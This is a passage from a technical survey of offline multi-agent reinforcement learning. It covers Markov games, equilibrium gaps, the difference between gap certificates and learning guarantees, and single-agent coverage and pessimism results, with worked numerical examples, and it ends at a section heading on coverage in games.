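# Bounding how far a multi-agent policy learned from logged data is from equilibrium

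## Markov games, the equilibrium gap and what a fixed dataset can show

Offline multi-agent reinforcement learning computes policies for several players from a fixed record of past play. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning looks for policies that collect a lot of reward over time. In the multi-agent version, several players act in one environment, as bidders do in an auction, and each player's reward depends on what the others do. In the offline version, the learner has only the record and cannot try anything out, as is usual where experiments would be expensive or unethical.

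A single decision-maker's policy can be judged by its expected reward. This standard is inadequate when there are several players, because a policy that gets high reward against its current opponents may do badly once one of them adapts. Multi-agent policies are therefore usually judged against an equilibrium, which is joint behavior from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A policy computed from finite data will hardly ever be an exact equilibrium, so the practical questions are how far it is from one and whether that distance can be reliably quantified without playing the game.

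### The model

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the standard model, now usually called a Markov game. Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Zhang, Bai and Jiang's *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) defines it as follows. There are $m$ players, a set of states $\mathcal S$, and a set of actions $\mathcal A_i$ for each player $i$. In state $s$, all players act simultaneously, and their actions form the joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$. Player $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s,\mathbf a)$, and the next state follows the probability distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf a)$, which depends only on the current state and joint action. With one player, this is a Markov decision process, the basic model of single-agent reinforcement learning.

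A joint policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over joint actions. If the players randomize independently, $\pi$ is a product policy, written $\pi=\pi_1\times\dots\times\pi_m$. A correlated policy lets their choices depend on a shared random signal, as drivers' choices do at a traffic light. We write $\pi_{-i}$ for the behavior of everyone except player $i$.

Authors use two conventions for how long play lasts. In the discounted version it never ends, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If single rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the discounted total is then at most $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the finite-horizon version play stops after $H$ steps, rewards simply add up, and the policy may change from step to step. In the discounted version, the value function and the Q-function of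 player $i$ are

$$V_i^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q_i^\pi(s,\mathbf a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ \mathbf a_0=\mathbf a\Big].$$

The first is player $i$'s expected return from state $s$ when all players follow $\pi$. The second is the same expectation when the players first take joint action $\mathbf a$ and then follow $\pi$.

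Q-functions satisfy a one-step consistency equation. From any candidate function $f$ of states and joint actions, the policy-specific Bellman operator $\mathcal T_i^\pi$ produces a new function $\mathcal T_i^\pi f$, whose value at state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf a$ is

$$r_i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in\mathcal S}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,f(s',\pi),$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',\mathbf a')$ over the joint actions $\mathbf a'$ that $\pi$ picks in $s'$. In words: take the reward now and add the discounted prediction of $f$ for the next state. The true $Q_i^\pi$ is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged. This is useful because it allows a check on a candidate $f$ by someone who does not know $Q_i^\pi$: apply the operator and measure how far the result is from $f$. That distance is the Bellman error. The operator contains no maximum and no strategic element at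 all, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, the game-theoretic side disappears once one fixes the joint policy.

The last piece of notation is the occupancy of a policy, the discounted share of time that play spends at each state and joint action:

$$d^\pi(s,\mathbf a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb 1\{s_t=s,\ \mathbf a_t=\mathbf a\}\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one. A policy's value is its average reward under this distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$. Data from parts of the game that the policy never visits therefore give no direct information about its value, and missing data from parts it visits often can make the value impossible to determine.

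### Three kinds of equilibrium

Equilibrium concepts differ in which unilateral deviations from $\pi$ they rule out. A unilateral deviation is the joint policy that results when one player changes its behavior and the others keep following $\pi$.

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which no player $i$ can gain by replacing $\pi_i$ with another policy. The most profitable replacement is the player's best response. Finding it is a single-agent problem, because once the others' behavior is fixed, player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

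The two weaker notions allow players' actions to be correlated. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, describes them using a trusted mediator who draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends to each player their part of it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding to play something else before hearing the recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains even by reacting to the recommendation after hearing it. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call such a reaction a strategy modification, which maps the recommended action (and, in a Markov game, the situation) to the action played.

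In rock-paper-scissors, a distribution over moves can be a coarse correlated equilibrium without being a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the mediator picks uniformly among the six outcomes in which the players' moves differ. Each player then scores 0 on average. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays rock faces each move equally often and also averages 0. The same holds for always playing paper or scissors, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, with equal probability. Switching to scissors beats paper and ties scissors, which raises the player's average score from 0 to 1/2. A similar switch works after every recommendation, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

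Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. People use the weaker notions mainly because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Outside two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, computing one is PPAD-hard, which most researchers take as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes its target from Nash to coarse correlated equilibrium for this reason.

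### The equilibrium gap

Let $\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)$ be the set of unilateral deviations open to player $i$ under the chosen equilibrium concept. The most that player $i$ can gain, starting from the initial state $s_0$, is

$$g_i(\pi)=\max\big\{\,V_i^{\pi'}(s_0)-V_i^{\pi}(s_0)\ :\ \pi'\in\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)\,\big\},$$

and the equilibrium gap is the largest of these gains, $\max_i g_i(\pi)$. Zhang and colleagues define it this way for all three equilibria, with deviations limited to a chosen policy class. A policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium.

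Other authors add the gains up. Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, use $\sum_i g_i(\pi)$, so "$\varepsilon$-approximate" is a stricter demand in their theorems. For a product policy no $g_i$ is negative, since a player can always "deviate" to the policy already in use. With two players it follows that

$$\max(g_1,g_2)\ \le\ g_1+g_2\ \le\ 2\max(g_1,g_2).$$

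The left side is an equality when only one player can gain, the right side when both can gain equally. With $m$ players the factor 2 becomes $m$, which matters when one compares theorems about large games. (For correlated policies a gain can be negative, because walking away from a useful signal may hurt the player who does it. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no gain be positive.)

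In a two-player zero-sum game the sum takes a simpler form. Write $\mu$ for the policy of player 1, who wants the total reward high, and $\nu$ for that of player 2, who wants it low. Player 1 can gain $V^{*,\nu}-V^{\mu,\nu}$, where the star marks a best response, and player 2 can gain $V^{\mu,\nu}-V^{\mu,*}$. In the sum the value of the pair itself cancels:

$$g_1+g_2=V^{*,\nu}(s_0)-V^{\mu,*}(s_0).$$

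This is the duality gap, which Abe and Kaneko (2021) call exploitability in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. The game's equilibrium value always lies between the two terms.

A game with one state and one step is enough to see the arithmetic. The entries are what player 2 pays player 1.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $a_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

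Suppose player 1 mixes evenly and player 2 plays $b_1$ three quarters of the time.

- Against player 2's mix, $a_1$ earns $0.75\cdot0.8+0.25\cdot0.2=0.65$ and $a_2$ earns $0.75\cdot0.4+0.25\cdot0.6=0.45$. The even mix earns the average, 0.55, so player 1 gains 0.10 by switching to $a_1$.
- Against player 1's even mix, $b_1$ costs player 2 $0.60$ and $b_2$ costs $0.40$. Player 2 now pays 0.55 and so gains 0.15 by switching to $b_2$.

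The largest gain is 0.15. The gains sum to 0.25, which equals the duality gap, $0.65-0.40$. Checking pure actions is enough because there is always a deterministic best response. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses $a_1$ a quarter of the time and player 2 mixes evenly. The equilibrium value is 0.5, which lies between 0.40 and 0.65.

When the rules of the game are known, the gap is easy to compute. Li and Huang (2026) report in *When Are We Near Nash?* that it takes one best-response computation per player, even in games where finding an equilibrium is intractable. This check is not available in the offline setting.

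### What the record contains

The dataset in Zhang and colleagues consists of $n$ independent tuples $(s,\mathbf a,\mathbf r,s')$ of a state, the joint action taken there, all players' rewards, and the next state. The pairs $(s,\mathbf a)$ come from a logging distribution $d_D$, and the next state follows the game's transition rule. Finite-horizon papers usually start from whole episodes instead. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) assumes $n$ episodes played by some exploration policy, which the learner need not know. Tuples from one episode depend on each other, but subsampling can extract an independent dataset whose size is of the same order.

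Estimating the value of a given joint policy from such data is the classical problem of off-policy evaluation. Abe and Kaneko argue that this is often the wrong problem in a game, because a policy's value against one particular opponent is of little use to someone who does not know which opponent they will face. The equilibrium gap is more relevant, but it involves a maximum over deviations, and the log may contain no data on the best one.

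In the table above, suppose the policy to evaluate is the pure pair $(a_2,b_2)$ and the log contains a million plays of exactly that pair. The log determines the pair's value, 0.6, but reveals almost nothing about its gap. If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, $(a_1,b_2)$ could have reward 1, which would give player 1 a gain of 0.4, and $(a_2,b_1)$ could have reward 0, which would give player 2 a gain of 0.6. The true gap is 0.2, but every gap from 0 to 0.6 fits the data, and more plays of the same pair would not narrow the range. The missing entry for $(a_1,b_1)$ does not affect the gap, because both players would have to change actions at once to reach it. The problem grows in games with many steps, since a single changed action early on can lead to states that are not in the log. Cui and Du, in their zero-sum paper, use this kind of ambiguity to prove an impossibility theorem.

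Even when the log covers every deviation, taking the maximum over noisy estimates overstates the gap on average, because the largest estimate tends to be one that erred upward. Searching only some of the deviations tends to understate it. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with games among thousands of agents, replaces the maximum with the best of three trained best-response learners and states that the result is a lower bound on the true exploitability. A small value may therefore mean that the policy is close to equilibrium or that the search was weak.

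### Certificates and guarantees

Two kinds of result give an upper bound on the gap, and they are easy to confuse because both are stated to hold "with probability at least $1-\delta$".

A gap certificate is a number $U(\mathcal D)$ that one can compute from the dataset $\mathcal D$ and that satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le U(\mathcal D)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

for the learned policy $\hat\pi$. A learning guarantee is a theorem, provable before anyone has seen the data, that typically has the shape

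$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{C\cdot K\cdot\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $K$ measures the complexity of the problem and $C$ is a concentrability coefficient, a number that grows as the log covers the relevant behavior less well. The guarantee explains what makes the gap shrink. It usually does not yield a number for the dataset at hand, because nobody can observe $C$. In their strategy-wise paper Cui and Du say outright that their coverage coefficients are unknown to the algorithm and appear only in the analysis and theorems.

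Neither kind of result implies a useful result of the other kind. In the discounted setting, $V_{\max}$ is always a valid certificate, but it is useless. A guarantee can give a very small bound on the gap under a coverage condition that fails without anyone noticing. Certificates also rest on assumptions, such as independence of the tuples, but the user has every quantity in the formula. For single-agent learning, Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommends deploying only once the certificate has fallen below the tolerable error. Abe and Kaneko's estimators are neither certificates nor guarantees. They converge to the true exploitability as data accumulate, but on a given dataset the estimate may well lie below it.

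The probability $1-\delta$ is over random draws of the dataset. With $\delta=0.05$, at most one in twenty datasets generated in the same way would produce a false bound. The bound from any one dataset is either true or false, and we can't tell which from $\delta$. Li and Huang need no $\delta$ for their certificates because they work with games whose rules are known exactly.

Rates such as $1/\sqrt n$ come from averaging. For the mean of $n$ independent returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error below $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 0.043 for a thousand returns and 0.021 for four thousand, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The bound is much less sensitive to $\delta$. With a thousand returns, lowering $\delta$ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, only raises the bound from 0.043 to 0.064. Bounding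 the errors of a thousand deviations at once, with $\delta=0.05$ for all of them together, raises it to 0.073, provided that each deviation has a thousand returns.

Certificates in games follow the same arithmetic. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026), where the analyst can simulate play at will, tightening the certificate from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the number of visits needed to each of 80 cells of the payoff table from 101 to 408. An offline learner cannot collect those extra visits. If the logging distribution gives zero probability to something the target policy does, $C$ is infinite and the $1/\sqrt n$ rate gives no guarantee for any $n$.

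## Coverage and pessimism in single-agent learning, up to 2021

Most of the tools used to prove bounds for games come from work on a single decision-maker. Let $J(\pi)=V^\pi(s_0)$ be the value of a policy from the initial state. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ against a comparator policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$. With only one player, nobody else can react, so the regret against the best policy $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium gap, and single-agent theory already bounds it. Single-agent work up to 2021 largely tried to prove such bounds under weaker assumptions about the logged data.

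### Covering every policy

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple form of the classical demand, which they trace to work by Munos in 2003. Call a distribution $\nu$ over states and actions admissible if some policy produces it after some number of steps. Uniform concentrability requires a finite $C$ such that

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\le C\qquad\text{for every admissible }\nu\text{ and all }s,a,$$

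where $d_D$ is the logging distribution. Their guarantee is for fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a function to the logged reward plus the discounted value that the previous fit predicts for the next state. It chooses each fit from a finite value-function class $\mathcal F$, the set of candidate functions. For a regret of at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, it needs a number of tuples of order

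$$\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

The guarantee also assumes completeness, meaning that the one-step update maps every function in the class to a function in the class. Szepesvári and Munos had already analysed methods of this type in 2005, using coefficients that compare the log with the distribution at each time step. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that these coefficients can be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as one that compares the log with a policy's whole occupancy.

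The condition covers every policy because the learner might output any of them. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, and an estimate can be far too high where the log has little data.

Requiring a small $C$ is a strong assumption. Even a log that spreads evenly over all states and actions can have a $C$ as large as the number of state-action pairs. Chen and Jiang also prove that in some environments no log is good enough. One example is a tree in which the player chooses among four actions ten times in a row and ends at one of $4^{10}$, or about a million, leaves. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except for one that does so slightly more often. Any logging distribution gives some leaf at most a millionth of its weight, and some policy goes straight to that leaf, so $C$ is at least a million. Whether $C$ can be small therefore depends partly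 on the environment, and it can be in some interesting cases, such as a small grid world that the player sees only through camera images. There, some logging distribution has a $C$ equal to the number of hidden grid states times the number of actions, however many images are possible.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) raises a simpler objection using a bandit, a problem with one state and one step, whose actions are called arms. A good arm fills most of the log, and a bad arm hardly appears. Finding a good policy should be easy, yet $C$ is huge because some policy plays the bad arm.

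### Covering one good policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the coefficient $C^\pi$ for a single policy $\pi$ as the smallest number with $d^\pi(s,a)\le C^\pi d_D(s,a)$ for all states and actions, where $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy. Single-policy concentrability requires only that $C^{\pi^*}$ be finite. In a bandit, $C^{\pi^*}$ is one divided by the best arm's share of the logged data.

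A learner that picks the arm with the highest average reward in the log can do badly even when $C^{\pi^*}$ is small. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and appears 900 times in a log of 1,000 plays. Each of the other 100 arms appears once and gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise 0. At least one of them almost certainly gave a 1 in the log, so the learner picks such an arm and loses 0.25 per play on average. More data does not necessarily fix this. For every log size of at least 500, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit whose best arm has at least a 91% share of the logging distribution and in which this rule still loses almost 0.3 on average.

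The remedy is pessimism, which means ranking options by a lower confidence bound. From each arm's average, subtract a bonus

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of times the arm appears and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of arms. (An arm that never appears gets an average of 0 and a bonus of 1.) With $\delta=0.05$, the bonus in the example is 0.07 for the best arm and 2.04 for each of the others. The best arm's score is 0.43, and a lucky arm's is $-1.04$.

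The argument for why this works takes two lines and applies far beyond bandits. Suppose we have pessimistic values $\underline J(\pi)$ that are below the true values $J(\pi)$ for all policies at once, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Then for any comparator $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \underline J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \underline J(\pi),$$
$$\text{so}\qquad J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi)-\underline J(\pi).$$

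The first inequality holds because the pessimistic values are valid, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximizes them. The final bound contains only the uncertainty about the comparator. Other policies that the log covers poorly get low pessimistic values and do not loosen the bound. In the bandit, the pessimistic value of the best arm is at most two bonuses below its true value, because its average can be one bonus too low before the bonus is subtracted. The regret is therefore at most $2b(a^*)$, or 0.14 in the example, and in general it shrinks like $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$, up to logarithms.

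Compare this with a learner who maximizes a plain estimate $\hat J$. The same steps give

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is the trouble, since the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upward. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation and show how to remove it when there are many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$ it estimates the reward plus the next value, subtracts a bonus $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest result. If with high probability the bonuses exceed the estimation errors at all states, actions and steps simultaneously, then

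$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The learner can compute every bonus in this formula but not their average, because the average is taken over the states that the unknown best policy visits. So the result is a learning guarantee, not a gap certificate, even though it contains no explicit concentrability coefficient.

In linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case rate of their pessimistic algorithm by more than factors of the dimension and the horizon. Rashidinejad and colleagues find an exception to pessimism's optimality in bandits. When the best arm makes up more than half of the log, choosing the most frequent arm has an error that shrinks exponentially in $n$. They prove that no setting of the lower-confidence-bound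 rule is optimal both in this case and when the best arm is rarer. In bandits with two or more states, however, the rule comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate for any $C^{\pi^*}$.

### A confidence set of value functions

Bonuses are easy to compute when one can count visits, and linear models have a known formula. For a general value-function class, such as a set of neural networks, it is unclear how to compute a bonus that is valid at every state and action and still small enough to be useful. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without one. The two-line argument needs only a lower bound on each policy's value at the initial state. To get this bound, they collect all the functions in $\mathcal F$ that could be the policy's Q-function given the data, and take the lowest initial-state value that any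 of them gives.

The test for membership is the Bellman error. Write $\|g\|_{2,d}^2$ for the average of $g(s,a)^2$ under a distribution $d$. A candidate $f$ should have a small $\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{2,d_D}^2$, where $\mathcal T^\pi$ is the policy's Bellman operator. Nobody can compute this directly without knowing the transition probabilities. The obvious substitute uses the logged next states. Define

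$$\mathcal L(f',f,\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal D}\big(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2.$$

Setting $f'=f$ gives the squared temporal-difference loss, which compares $f$ with its own prediction one step later. This loss has a bias that no amount of data removes. Given $s$ and $a$, the target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ is random, with mean $(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)$. The average squared distance from a fixed number to a random target is the squared distance to the target's mean plus the target's variance. Hence

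$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(f,f,\pi)\big]=\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{2,d_D}^2+\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_D}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(f(s',\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is transition noise. When the next state is random, this term penalizes functions that give the possible next states different values, even if those values are correct. Chen and Jiang derive the same formula for the version of the operator that uses the best next action.

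In a small example of this problem, there is only one action and $\gamma=0.9$. The start state gives reward 0 and leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives reward 1, or a bad state, which gives reward 0. The episode then ends. The start state makes up four fifths of the logged data, and the good and bad states make up a tenth each. The function class contains the true Q-function and a "flat" function that assigns the same value to the good and bad states.

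| Candidate | Start | Good | Bad | Plain loss | Best fit to its targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Q-function | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0 |
| Flat function | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

The three loss columns are averages over infinitely much data. By the plain loss, the flat function wins. The last column ranks the two correctly and equals their squared Bellman errors. It comes from the corrected loss

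$$\mathcal E(f,\pi)=\mathcal L(f,f,\pi)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(f',f,\pi).$$

The second term is the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves when predicting the targets of $f$, which are held fixed. The ideal predictor is $\mathcal T^\pi f$, and its remaining loss is exactly the transition noise. Subtracting this noise leaves the Bellman error. Chen and Jiang credit this correction to Antos and colleagues (2008). An older remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, but Xie and Jiang point out that this is unrealistic without a simulator.

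The method assumes completeness because the subtraction works only if the class contains $\mathcal T^\pi f$, at least approximately. If the class in the example contained only the flat function, that function would also be the best available fit to its own targets. The corrected loss would then be 0, so the flat function would pass the test even though it is wrong.

The confidence set of a policy is now

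$$\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathcal E(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ must be large enough that sampling error does not exclude the true Q-function. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all policies in a finite policy class $\Pi$ at once, it is enough to take

$$\varepsilon=\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F},$$

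where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ measures how far the class is from realizability, that is, from containing the Q-function of every policy in $\Pi$. If realizability holds exactly, then $Q^\pi$ is in the set, and

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}}f(s_0,\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}}f(s_0,\pi).$$

Otherwise, each side needs a slack of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}/(1-\gamma)$. The left side is the pessimistic value, and the right side is the optimistic value. The learned policy is the one in $\Pi$ with the highest pessimistic value.

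The user has to supply $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ but cannot determine it from the data. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the problem to future work on model selection.

### From Bellman error to value error

The interval is valid, but it might be wide. To bound its width, we need to know how wrong a function's prediction at the initial state can be if its Bellman error is small. The answer is an exact identity, which Xie and Jiang use as the basis of their analysis. For any function $f$ and any policy $\pi$,

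$$f(s_0,\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a)-(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

To derive it, let play follow $\pi$ and look at the expected Bellman error at step $t$, which is $\mathbb E_\pi[f(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]$. Multiply it by $\gamma^t$ and add up over all steps:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_\pi[f(s_t,a_t)]-\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E_\pi[f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]-\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_\pi[r_t].$$

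The second sum is the first without its opening term, so everything cancels except $\mathbb E_\pi[f(s_0,a_0)]=f(s_0,\pi)$. The third sum is $J(\pi)$, which gives the left side of the identity. The right side is the same discounted sum of Bellman errors, written as an average under the occupancy, with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ canceling the $1-\gamma$ in the occupancy's definition.

If the average Bellman error is 0.01, the value is therefore off by 0.1 when $\gamma=0.9$ and by 1 when $\gamma=0.99$. Standard analyses of fitted Q-iteration have a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times larger when $\gamma=0.99$. The identity has no absolute values, so errors of opposite sign cancel. The flat function in the table is 0.5 too low at the good state and 0.5 too high at the bad one. Play visits both equally often, so the prediction at the start, 0.45, is exact.

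### How far the log carries

One mismatch is left. The identity needs the Bellman error under the policy's occupancy $d^\pi$, whereas the confidence set controls it under the logging distribution $d_D$. Xie and colleagues measure the exchange rate between the two directly. For a target distribution $d$, they define

$$\mathscr C(d;d_D,\mathcal F,\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{2,d}^2}{\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{2,d_D}^2}.$$

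This is the largest factor by which the squared Bellman error of any function in the class can grow when one moves from the log to the target. It never exceeds the largest density ratio. For any function $g$,

$$\|g\|_{2,d}^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\,d_D(s,a)\,g(s,a)^2\ \le\ \Big(\max_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\Big)\|g\|_{2,d_D}^2,$$

and setting $g=f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ gives the claim.

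The Bellman-error ratio can also be much smaller than the density ratio. Suppose a one-step problem has two doses of a drug, 1 and 2, and the benefit is proportional to the dose. The class contains the functions $f_\theta(\text{dose})=\theta\cdot\text{dose}$, and the true slope is $\theta^*$. Because there is only one step, the Bellman error is the error in the predicted reward, $(\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\text{dose}$. Suppose dose 1 makes up 99% of the log and dose 2 makes up 1%, and we want to evaluate always giving dose 2. The density ratio is $1/0.01=100$. The mean squared error is $4(\theta-\theta^*)^2$ under the target and $(0.99\cdot1+0.01\cdot4)(\theta-\theta^*)^2=1.03(\theta-\theta^*)^2$ under the log, so the Bellman-error ratio is $4/1.03\approx3.9$. If dose 2 had never occurred in the log, the density ratio would be infinite and the Bellman-error ratio would be 4.

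The ratio falls below 100 only because every function in the class makes benefit proportional to dose. If the class allowed any pair of benefits for the two doses, it would include a function that is wrong only at dose 2, and the ratio would again be 100. A restrictive class gives a tighter bound from the same log, but the bound is false if benefits level off at higher doses.

### The resulting guarantee

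With these parts the regret bound is short. Let $\pi$ be the comparator and $f$ the function in its confidence set with the lowest prediction at $s_0$, and abbreviate $\mathscr C(d^\pi;d_D,\mathcal F,\pi)$ to $\mathscr C$. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi)-f(s_0,\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{2,d^\pi}}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{\mathscr C}}{1-\gamma}\,\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{2,d_D}.$$

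The steps use the pessimism argument, the telescoping identity together with the fact that an average is at most the root of the average square, and the definition of the ratio. If realizability and completeness hold exactly, membership in the confidence set keeps the last factor of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. If they hold only approximately, an error remains that does not shrink with $n$.

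If the log came from a policy in $\Pi$, that policy has a ratio of 1. The learned policy is therefore never much worse than the one that produced the data, however narrow the data are. The full theorem in Xie and colleagues also handles comparators that the log only partly covers, by splitting the comparator's occupancy into a covered part and a remainder. The remainder adds little to the bound if the functions with the highest and lowest predictions in the confidence set have nearly the same Bellman errors there. The best split depends on the unknown environment, but only the proof uses it, so the split does not need tuning.

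The constants are another matter. Following them through the proof gives a bound of about

$$\frac{27\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathscr C\,\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a million functions, a million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and perfect coverage ($\mathscr C=1$), the bound drops below the trivial value $V_{\max}$ only after 2.2 million tuples and reaches a tenth of $V_{\max}$ after about 220 million. The true regret may be far smaller, because the constants come from a chain of rounded-up inequalities. The formula is much more useful for its dependence on $n$ and coverage than for its numerical value.

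The algorithm is also hard to compute, since it has to evaluate every policy in the class pessimistically. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that replaces the confidence set with a penalty on the corrected loss and improves the policy in small steps. Its error bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. For linear classes the rate improves to $n^{-1/3}$. *OPRIDE* (2026), a paper on offline learning from preferences, still uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as its backbone algorithm.

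In the linear case, one can partly check coverage from the data. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the feature vector and $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is the average of $\phi\phi^{\mathsf T}$ over the dataset, the regret bound is proportional to the average of $\sqrt{\phi^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}\phi}$ under the comparator's occupancy. One can compute $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ from the log, and if it has full rank, the log contains some information about every direction in feature space. This check does not test whether the linear model is correct.

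In the general case, the learner can compute the pessimistic value, which is a lower bound on what $\hat\pi$ earns if the assumptions on the class hold. Certifying a small regret also requires an upper bound on what the best policy could earn. The highest optimistic value over all policies in $\Pi$ is such a bound, but it can stay high if the log covers even one policy badly. A single-agent learner does not need this bound to find a good policy, since pessimism alone already gives one. With several players, the equilibrium gap compares the joint policy with its best unilateral deviations, so pessimistic values for the policy are not enough. Zhang and colleagues, who extend the confidence sets and the Bellman-error ratio to Markov games, therefore use the optimistic values as well.

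## Why data must cover each player's deviations (2022)

In single-agent learning, a log that covers one good policy is enough, because a pessimistic learner avoids whatever the log covers badly. In their zero-sum paper, Cui and Du show that covering one equilibrium is not enough for games. The log must also cover whatever either player could do while the other sticks to the equilibrium.

### Three levels of coverage

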